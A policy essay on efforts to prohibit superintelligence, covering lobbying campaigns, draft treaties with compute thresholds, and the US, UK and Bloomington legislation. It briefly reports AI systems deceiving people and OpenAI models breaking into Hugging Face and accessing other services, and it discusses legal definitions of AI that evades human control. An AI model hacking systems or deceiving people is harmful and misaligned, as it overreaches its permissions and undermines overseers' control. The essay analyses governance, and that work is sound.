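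Campaigners need a precedent for getting rival powers to give something up. A witness who warned a Canadian House of Commons committee about superintelligence cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and which every country eventually ratified, according to a record published by the Government of Canada. The protocol shows that a restriction can become universal. But by 1987 scientists had already measured a hole in the ozone layer, and chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell. Campaigners against superintelligence have no comparable measurement, and the companies pursuing superintelligence don't regard narrower AI as an adequate substitute.

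### What lawmakers have signed

More than 100 British parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's campaign by December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), which cites The Guardian. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the total at 125 by 5 May 2026, with 32 in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, about one in fifteen members of the two houses. ControlAI claims only "100+". The campaign's supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

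These lawmakers did not endorse a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain, which they signed, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", but it asks the government only to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto. Some advocates of regulation want it to be worldwide, which would still fall short of prohibition. One said in Fortune (2026), after the Hugging Face attack, that global regulation would be difficult but "must urgently be the goal".

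Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wants more than his British signatories agreed to, arguing that "countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. ControlAI also drafted the bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. A better measure of British support for a ban is the group of more than 70 parliamentarians who asked for one in September 2026. Downing Street refused their request.

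The Canadian statement goes much further, calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. More than 30 politicians had signed it by mid-2026, including the Liberal former cabinet ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, Conservative MPs and several senators. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so the number of signatures doesn't show exactly how many lawmakers considered the text themselves. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada also carries an endorsement from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who describes the lawmakers as "calling for an international prohibition on superintelligence".

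That request fits stage three closely, because the signatories want their government to seek a ban that covers other countries. It also seems harder to agree to than the milder British text. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, so roughly a quarter signed. In Britain, most of the 125 signatures came from a little over 160 meetings. The difference in wording may explain much of the gap, although ControlAI had also been lobbying in Britain for longer.

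Canadian committees have also heard the case for a ban in public. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's United States director, testified to a Canadian Senate committee studying AI in the information and communication technology sector. In April 2026, a Senate committee witness urged the federal government to ban superintelligence to protect democracy and prevent human extinction, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026).

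ControlAI's work in Germany looks less developed. A version of its *Campaign Statement* for Germany opens by demanding protection for Germans but then asks Canada to negotiate the ban, apparently because somebody copied the Canadian text without changing the country's name. In the United States, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote in November 2026 that Congress must "ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was asking for an American law, but British abolitionists also began with a national law.

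### A compute cap from 2023

Two draft treaties show what a worldwide ban might require. Miotti wrote the earlier one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while working at Conjecture, an AI company. The draft's main rule limits compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, as a rough proxy for the system's capability.

Article II sets two thresholds. Parties must prohibit any system, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers and users of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations must show that they follow safety rules, which might include outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The same article bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need. Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, because better algorithms keep reducing the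 compute a dangerous system requires.

The upper limit applies to possession and use as well as development. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The draft makes no exception for existing systems, so read literally it would have outlawed GPT-4. It also defines human-level AI as AI that performs at a human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", which arguably describes systems now on sale. A government that wanted to ban only superintelligence would therefore have had to accept a much broader ban to sign the draft.

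The draft treaty mostly lists issues to settle later. Parties must report the size and location of their large concentrations of AI chips, and they accept that someone must be able to check those sites and find secret ones. But they promise only to negotiate about admitting independent evaluators to their territory and creating an agency to enforce the treaty. That agency could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely, so the cap is a moratorium.

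The duties within each country are firmer. Every party must have a tested plan for stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the limit, and for cutting off access to a dangerous model. Parties must also protect whistleblowers and join a hotline between national leaders.

The treaty's weakest part is its response to breaches. Parties must investigate credible threats and report anyone they suspect of developing forbidden AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. They would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty sets no penalty for a government that breaks it. Governments must prohibit the listed activities at home, but they can decide whether an offender goes to prison or pays a fine.

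### MIRI's draft of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, fills many of these gaps. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorized development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A prosecutor who could rely on this presumption would not have to prove the developer's intent.

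The table sets the thresholds in both drafts beside those in existing laws.

| Training compute above | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ operations | Safety rules (2023 draft) |
| 10²² operations | Approval and monitoring (2025 draft) |
| 10²³ operations | Ban on further training of existing models (2025 draft) |
| 10²⁴ operations | Ban (both drafts) |
| 10²⁵ operations | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act |
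| 10²⁶ operations | Duties under California's frontier law |

Both drafts would therefore ban new systems at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. MIRI's draft would let people keep using those models but not train them much further. It allows continued use partly because many of the models are free to download and nobody could recall them.

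For a new training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

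Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. Parties would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving any. Private companies could still own the data centres.

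The limits on chips and training work together. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who hid a small cluster would have to keep it running undetected for that long to break the main ban.

Better algorithms could undermine the limit on training compute. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that takes about 80 times as much compute today. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The group to watch would be fairly small, since the draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands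 of people have the necessary skills.

Supporters of open science will find these restrictions the hardest part to accept. Although Scher and his colleagues call them "normally a bad idea", they think a ban on large training runs would fail without them. That seems right if algorithms keep improving at roughly the estimated rate, but it means the treaty would forbid some research as well as large training runs.

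The United States and China would run the agreement together through an Executive Council, at least at first. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body below it. The council would also have to approve "challenge inspections", which a party requests when it suspects another of cheating. On its own, this article seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. To compensate, the draft allows both to rely on their own satellites and intelligence services.

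Governments that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to "other means" of disrupting the work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or military strikes. According to the draft's commentary, putting chips in known places would also make them easier to disable if a member kept breaking the rules.

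The draft is less specific about criminal law. Its first article requires governments to "prohibit and prevent" development in their territory, and its commentary cites the 1998 American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for controlling private industry. That law made it a federal crime to develop or possess chemical weapons. A country that followed the precedent would criminalize attempts to build superintelligence, as Nadelmann's third and fourth stages require.

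Scher and his colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that governments lack the political will to adopt it. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries, which are much closer to what governments are now discussing.

### The United Nations

The UN has created forums to discuss AI, but none has a mandate to prohibit it. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes research without recommending policies, and it doesn't cover military AI. Despite these limits, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 to exchange views on cooperation, not to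 draft a treaty.

In September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, according to AP. The Council matters to a prohibition campaign because it can bind every UN member without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. It did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to ban private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could in principle require every state to criminalize private attempts to build superintelligence.

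But any permanent member could veto it, and the United States has been hostile to much weaker measures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. President Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

### The United States and China

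American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handle economic relations between their countries, led the dialogue. The setting suggests that their governments saw AI partly as another dispute to manage.

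After Trump met Xi later that month, the White House announced that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would convene by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name only reflects Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a separate channel for defusing serious AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

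Settling those details could take time. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need a system that requires its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks an AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

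Bessent set out somewhat wider aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are methods for developing AI more carefully, and he said in the same speech that he expected the competition to continue. Six days later his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed.

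Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Reuters reports that Bessent afterwards announced that the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military action without a human being involved. This is the closest the two governments have come to a shared prohibition on AI, but neither included it in a written statement. It also covers only military uses of AI, so it does not limit the capabilities of the systems companies build. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in writing on a narrower rule, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

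The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is not clear whether the delegations met as planned.

An incident channel would resemble the hotline in Miotti's draft, but rivals can set one up without giving up anything dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests the same year, then went on building warheads for decades. The channel would therefore be weak evidence of movement towards a ban, even if it proved useful in a crisis.

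### Who could play Norway's part?

The campaign against superintelligence needs a government to adopt its goal as policy and invite other countries to negotiate, as Norway did for the ban on cluster munitions. The United States and Britain have rejected the idea, and China has talked about managing risks. A smaller country may have made an offer that attracted little notice, but judging by their requests, the campaigners still seem to be looking for a sponsor.

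Canada would be a natural choice to lead negotiations on a ban, since it did so for landmines. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa the following year to sign a treaty banning the weapons, and 122 of them did. The Canadian lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement are in effect asking for a second Ottawa process, though so far they do not speak for the government.

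The United States, Britain, the EU and Canada have all signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It commits them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use or regulate AI. The treaty was drafted on the assumption that AI development will continue, so it offers campaigners for a ban little beyond a list of governments willing to negotiate.

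Norway's method also fits superintelligence poorly because a treaty among countries with no frontier developers would not stop anyone from building it. MIRI's draft therefore reverses the order of the Oslo Process and begins with the United States and China. MIRI estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

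Some middle-sized countries have more influence over frontier AI than Norway had over cluster bombs. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the chips used for AI. If the Netherlands joined a treaty that restricted exports of these machines, it could slow frontier developers in countries that refused to sign. But the US government has long pressed the Dutch government to limit what ASML sells to China, and it would surely object if the Dutch applied the same controls to American companies.

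## Has building superintelligence been made a crime anywhere?

No country has made it a crime to build superintelligence. Legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills to do so in September 2026, but neither has become law. The only ban that a legislature appears to have passed is in Bloomington, Indiana, where the city council adopted it in November. Indiana doesn't allow its cities to imprison people for breaking local ordinances, so a developer there would risk only a fine and perhaps a lawsuit. Superintelligence is far from Nadelmann's fourth stage, which requires criminal laws and police action in much of the world, coordinated by treaties.

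The table compares the American bill, ControlAI's draft of the British bill and the Bloomington ordinance. The mental element is what a defendant must have known or intended.

| | American bill | British bill (draft) | Bloomington ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or attempting to | Developing, deploying or operating it, or facilitating its development | Developing or deploying it in the city |
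| Definition | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading state authorities | AI that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself |
| Mental element | Not specified in the sponsors' summaries | Intent or recklessness for development; intent for deployment and operation | Unclear |
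| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | Up to life in prison; companies pay up to £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater | Fines; the author mentions $2,500 a day |
| International clause | Government must pursue agreements against it | Home Secretary must seek a worldwide ban | None reported |
| Status | In committee in November 2026 | Introduced in September 2026; government opposed | Passed in November 2026; not yet enforceable, according to its author |

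### The American bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The sponsors cited the summer's incidents and AI companies' own promises. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they note that OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if it could no longer operate its technology safely. Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments, and the sponsors argued that none of the three had done much to keep them.

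Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their one-page summary from 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", so a system that only equals people at many tasks would no longer qualify.

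Under either wording, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity. The summary of 3 September gave "overthrowing or undermining" the American government as an example, but the later release mentions only overthrowing it. The narrower wording is better because ordinary propaganda can undermine a government.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with none of the Statement on Superintelligence's conditions for lifting the ban. It would also pause other advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Few government departments fill every post, so the pause could last for years if "fully staffed" were read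 literally.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a product, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Frontier development would become a licensed business, as privateering was, while superintelligence would stay illegal.

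Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify their own functions. Stan cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which treats self-modification as a warning sign. If Casar's description is accurate, the precursor ban could matter sooner than the main one, because some current systems already deceive people.

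Anyone who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors call this similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but since 2004 federal law has set a minimum of 25 years for making atomic weapons without authority. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

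The sponsors' summaries don't specify what a defendant must have known or intended. American courts usually presume that a serious federal offence requires some guilty knowledge, even if the statute doesn't mention any. A researcher with no reason to suspect that a project would produce superintelligence would therefore probably have a defence.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. Pinsent Masons quotes a definition from the bill that is almost word for word the one in the campaign group ControlAI's own draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The definition, which does not refer to human intelligence, covers AI that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the government,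 the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police).

Under the draft, a person commits an offence by intentionally working to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Reckless work is also an offence, meaning work that carries a substantial risk of producing or facilitating superintelligence, where the person neglected that risk or carried on despite it when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. Deploying or operating a superintelligence is an offence only if done intentionally.

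Besides superintelligence itself, the draft restricts what ControlAI calls precursors. The Home Secretary would have to designate four skills as precursors: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Each counts only if an AI system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Work designed to make a system materially better at any of them counts as facilitating superintelligence. Automating AI research is a separate offence with the same maximum penalty.

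That penalty is life imprisonment for individuals. A company could face a further fine for each day an offence continued, and the court would have to order the models, code and hardware involved destroyed, except anything needed as evidence. A court could convict both the company and any engineer who took part in the project. To avoid conviction, engineers would have to show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known of one and took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches would have immunity.

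Under the draft, a defendant accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not escape conviction by showing that the work was for humanity's benefit or followed a voluntary safety code. In deciding whether someone was reckless, a court could give credit for precautions against creating a superintelligence, but not for plans to manage one afterwards. The draft therefore rules out an argument that the Statement leaves open, that a sufficiently careful company should be free to go ahead. It also binds the Crown, so a government laboratory would not be exempt.

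ControlAI gives these powers to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for the police, rather than to the department that handles AI policy. Inspectors could enter company premises and test a model without letting its developer watch. The Home Secretary could suspend work likely to contribute to superintelligence, and could restrict a dangerous system for up to six months at a time even if its developer had broken no rule. These powers are much closer to the policing of stage four than the EU's or California's rules for frontier models are. The text still needs editing, however, because the fine for ignoring official precautions is attached to a subsection that creates no offence.

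### Bloomington's ordinance

Bloomington's council passed a resolution against AGI research in the summer of 2026. In October one of its members, Dave Rollo, introduced an ordinance to ban the technology itself. The ordinance covers AI capable of "vastly outperforming any human" and of improving itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. That definition is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, although people in Bloomington have called the ordinance a ban on AGI. The council passed it after dropping possible fines for users and a requirement that 95 per cent of eligible voters agree to any repeal.

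Rollo says the city can't currently enforce the ban, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies and when AI will reach it. He also doubts that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would matter. State law caps an Indiana city's fine for a first violation of an ordinance like this one at that amount. Fines hadn't stopped British slave merchants either, but Bloomington has no power to create a felony.

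Rollo hopes that hundreds of cities will pass similar laws and force legislators at higher levels to take the subject seriously. He also thinks local bans could give individuals grounds to sue AI companies and seek injunctions. Earlier local bans in American cities had mixed results. Many cities declared themselves nuclear-free zones in the 1980s, but the federal government kept its weapons, and in 1990 a federal court struck down the ordinance in Oakland, California. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more influence in 1976, when its council halted some genetic engineering research at Harvard and MIT, then let it resume within a year under safety rules. Cambridge could do this because the laboratories were in the city, whereas Bloomington has no frontier developer.

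Local votes on data centres may do more to slow frontier AI. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes cites a count of roughly 45 data-centre ballot measures in the November 2026 elections, and about 33 restrictive measures passed. But voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

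### Would these laws catch a current training run?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Suppose a company now begins training a similar model.

The American pause would stop the training run. Training GPT-4 probably took more computing than the bill's threshold, and training a leading model in 2026 almost certainly takes far more. Prosecutors would need to prove how much computing the company had used, but wouldn't need to prove what the model could do.

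The permanent ban is harder to apply. The definition of 3 September covers AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what many people mean by AGI, so Brockman's remark would come close to an admission. Astra could then have been illegal from the start, and the new department would have had to supervise its destruction. The definition of 23 September is harder to meet, but the sponsors' summaries don't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert. A model like Astra might well outperform the average adult at most desk-based tasks, but outperforming the best expert in most fields would be much harder. In either case, a prosecutor who wanted to stop the run early would have to prove what the unfinished model would be able to do.

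Nobody has shown that a current model could destroy or disempower humanity, so that half of the definition probably wouldn't apply. The precursor ban might apply if the ability to deceive people were enough on its own.

ControlAI's draft would apply only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work happened in the United Kingdom. It would not cover a run that OpenAI planned and carried out in America. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the draft could cover one of its runs even if the chips were abroad.

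The finished model probably wouldn't meet the British definition. It could not neutralise the army, although a prosecutor might argue that a model able to hack computers undetected can "circumvent" the police. But the company could still commit a crime by training it. The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk, is close to the kind of hacking the draft describes as a precursor skill. A company that set out to make its next model materially better at such attacks would be intentionally facilitating superintelligence under the draft, even if it only wanted to help customers find weaknesses in their own systems.

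If the hacking skill improved as a side effect of general training, the court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. The company might also break the separate ban on automated research if it let AI choose and run experiments without a person approving each important stage.

Sanders and Casar's first definition was far broader than the British one. Under their summary, AI that equalled ordinary professionals in many fields would have counted as superintelligence. The British definition would cover such AI only if it could also overcome the authorities. But the British definition doesn't require general intelligence, so a specialized cyberweapon that could disable the police and the army might meet it even if it could do nothing else.

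Bloomington's definition would almost certainly not cover a model like Astra, which does not vastly outperform every human. Rollo places the threshold at the point where AI does essentially all of its own training, which he expects soon. Indiana Public Media reports that some experts, including Fred Cate, an Indiana University law professor who works on cybersecurity, say AI has already reached the threshold.

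### Are the definitions too vague?

Cate compares the Bloomington ban to an ordinance against "drugs that are too strong", under which nobody would know which drugs were covered. The objection matters more when the penalty is prison. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they prohibit, and a defendant facing 20 years would surely ask what "most domains" means. ControlAI's British draft joins its four authorities with "and", so a defendant could argue that a system counts as a superintelligence only if it can overcome all of them.

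Legislators haven't agreed on a definition either. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter, the programme would look for systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match people across most domains and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. This combination is narrower than the definition in Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, under which matching people across a broad range of tasks was enough.

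Drug laws deal with Cate's problem with lists. The 1961 convention names the substances it covers, and the 1988 convention adds precursor chemicals that traffickers use to make drugs. ControlAI's draft takes a similar approach. The Home Secretary would specify the precursors in regulations and could add tests and thresholds for judging whether a system had materially improved. The Home Secretary would also have to explain to Parliament how each required precaution reduced a particular danger, and review the explanation at least every six months. Developers would then know what officials expected of them. If they ignored the rules and so contributed to the risk, a court would normally treat them as reckless.

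This is a good answer to the complaint that developers wouldn't know what to do, but it doesn't show that the rules would target the right things. Chemists know how acetic anhydride turns morphine into heroin, but nobody knows how much better at hacking an AI system can get before it is close to superintelligence, or whether hacking skill is a useful guide to that at all. A court might convict people of facilitating something that their work would never have produced. The compute threshold in the American bill makes clear what is illegal, but it covers models that may be harmless.

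Rollo defends his ordinance by saying that enforcement was never really the point. Cate agrees that AI poses serious risks and needs regulation, but he would rather the city act on things it controls, such as by setting strict policies for road cameras and for buying digital technology. He seems right about what would affect Bloomington's residents most, but his suggestions would do nothing about superintelligence, which was Rollo's reason for writing the ordinance.

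### How governments and legislators have responded

More than 70 MPs and peers who wanted a British ban wrote to Burnham on 11 September, asking him to support Sobel's bill. According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They ranged from John McDonnell on Labour's left to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement with "a coalition of the willing".

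The government had already decided not to support the ban when Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that day that it was instead exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. The government had also been cautious before the bill existed. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a written answer from December 2025 in which Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that people must take the possibility seriously. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records an exchange in the House of Lords the following month in which its definition was still "the subject of ongoing debate". That debate is a reason to draft a law carefully, but it can't fully explain the refusal, because a government that wanted a ban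 could propose its own definition.

Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Few such bills pass, and Sobel's had little chance without the government's help. The Commons scheduled the second reading for Friday 13 November, but bills of this kind usually wait behind other private members' bills, and a single MP can block an undebated one by shouting "object".

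The American bill has drawn support from within the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also endorsed a ban, speaking only for himself.

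Some people who share the sponsors' concerns were less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called the same day for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, but not for a ban.

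Landes reports that the bill was still in committee in both houses in November, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders plans to revive it that month. Democrats will then control both houses, so he may at least get a hearing. But the bill would probably need enough votes to override a veto by President Trump, who said the day before it was first introduced that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

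No treaty in force prohibits superintelligence, and both bills would oblige their governments to seek one. The American bill would have the new department work on this with the State Department and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. ControlAI's draft would require Britain to hold a ministerial meeting every six months and to seek an agreement that includes inspections and ways to induce other countries to join. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Britain banned its own slave trade without waiting for such an agreement, and its merchants couldn't legally avoid the ban by sailing from a foreign port. Under ControlAI's draft, however, a developer could avoid prosecution by moving the whole project abroad.

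## Could a ban on superintelligence be enforced almost everywhere?

Governments could probably enforce a ban on superintelligence almost everywhere for several years if the United States and China both wanted to. A serious attempt to build superintelligence still seems to need huge numbers of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to police than drug trafficking. That advantage will shrink as algorithms improve. Even nearly complete enforcement might not be enough if, as many campaigners believe, a single successful violation could kill everyone.

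By Nadelmann's fifth stage, the police have little enforcement left to do. For superintelligence, that would mean auditing data centres, tracing unaccounted-for chips and prosecuting the occasional hidden project.

Near the end of his 1990 article, Nadelmann lists the features that make an activity hard to suppress. The activity takes few resources and no special skill, offenders can easily hide it, and people seldom report it to the authorities. Demand for it is strong and lasting, and customers won't accept substitutes. Heroin dealing has nearly all of these features, while hijacking an airliner has almost none, since everyone on board is a witness.

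### Why the bans on trafficking fell short

Human trafficking shows that a popular ban can stall. The modern campaign against it began in the 1990s with strong American support, and nearly every country has joined the UN's 2000 protocol against it. Yet in *The Global Prohibition Regime Against Trafficking in Persons*, McDonald writes that prohibition regimes are "notably ineffective" against activities of this kind, and therefore finds the modest number of convictions unsurprising.

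Laws against human trafficking are hard to enforce, in part because it is hard to bring cases to court. *Explaining the under-performance of the anti-human-trafficking campaign* (McDonald, 2014) reviews American research on why more than a decade of effort had produced so few convictions. Victims of sex trafficking were difficult to work with, juries were unsympathetic, and police, prosecutors and judges had their own priorities. Scorecard Diplomacy's *Human Trafficking* reports that prosecutions and convictions rose worldwide between 2003 and 2014, but that the crime still went largely unpunished.

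Many countries that ban trafficking also permit prostitution, and people disagree about whether the legal trade encourages trafficking. A ban on superintelligence that left most frontier AI legal would raise a similar dispute, because the legal industry would keep training the staff and buying the chips that a secret project would need.

Drugs are harder still to suppress. According to the drug policy researcher Kilmer, many are easy to produce and attractive to smugglers because they are worth so much for their weight. Kilmer estimates that Americans probably spend more than $100 billion a year on them. *Why Does The International Drug-Control System Fail?* (Ekici, 2016) describes how production rose in Peru and Bolivia when governments put pressure on coca growers in Colombia.

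Ekici, who represented Turkey at UN drug meetings, also shows that finding an illegal activity is not enough to stop it. Satellites can pick out poppy fields, but the Afghan government eradicated only about 1 per cent of them in 2014. Warlords who profited from the trade were American allies against the Taliban, so commanders mostly left them alone. After retaking the country, the Taliban banned poppy growing in 2022, and UN surveys found that cultivation fell by about 95 per cent within a year. This time the government controlled the countryside and was willing to act, although Myanmar then became the world's largest opium producer.

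### Resources and skill

Nobody knows what building superintelligence would require, but with present methods it would require far more than growing opium poppies does. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) bases its case for enforcement on the supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on ASML's machines. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of advanced chips.

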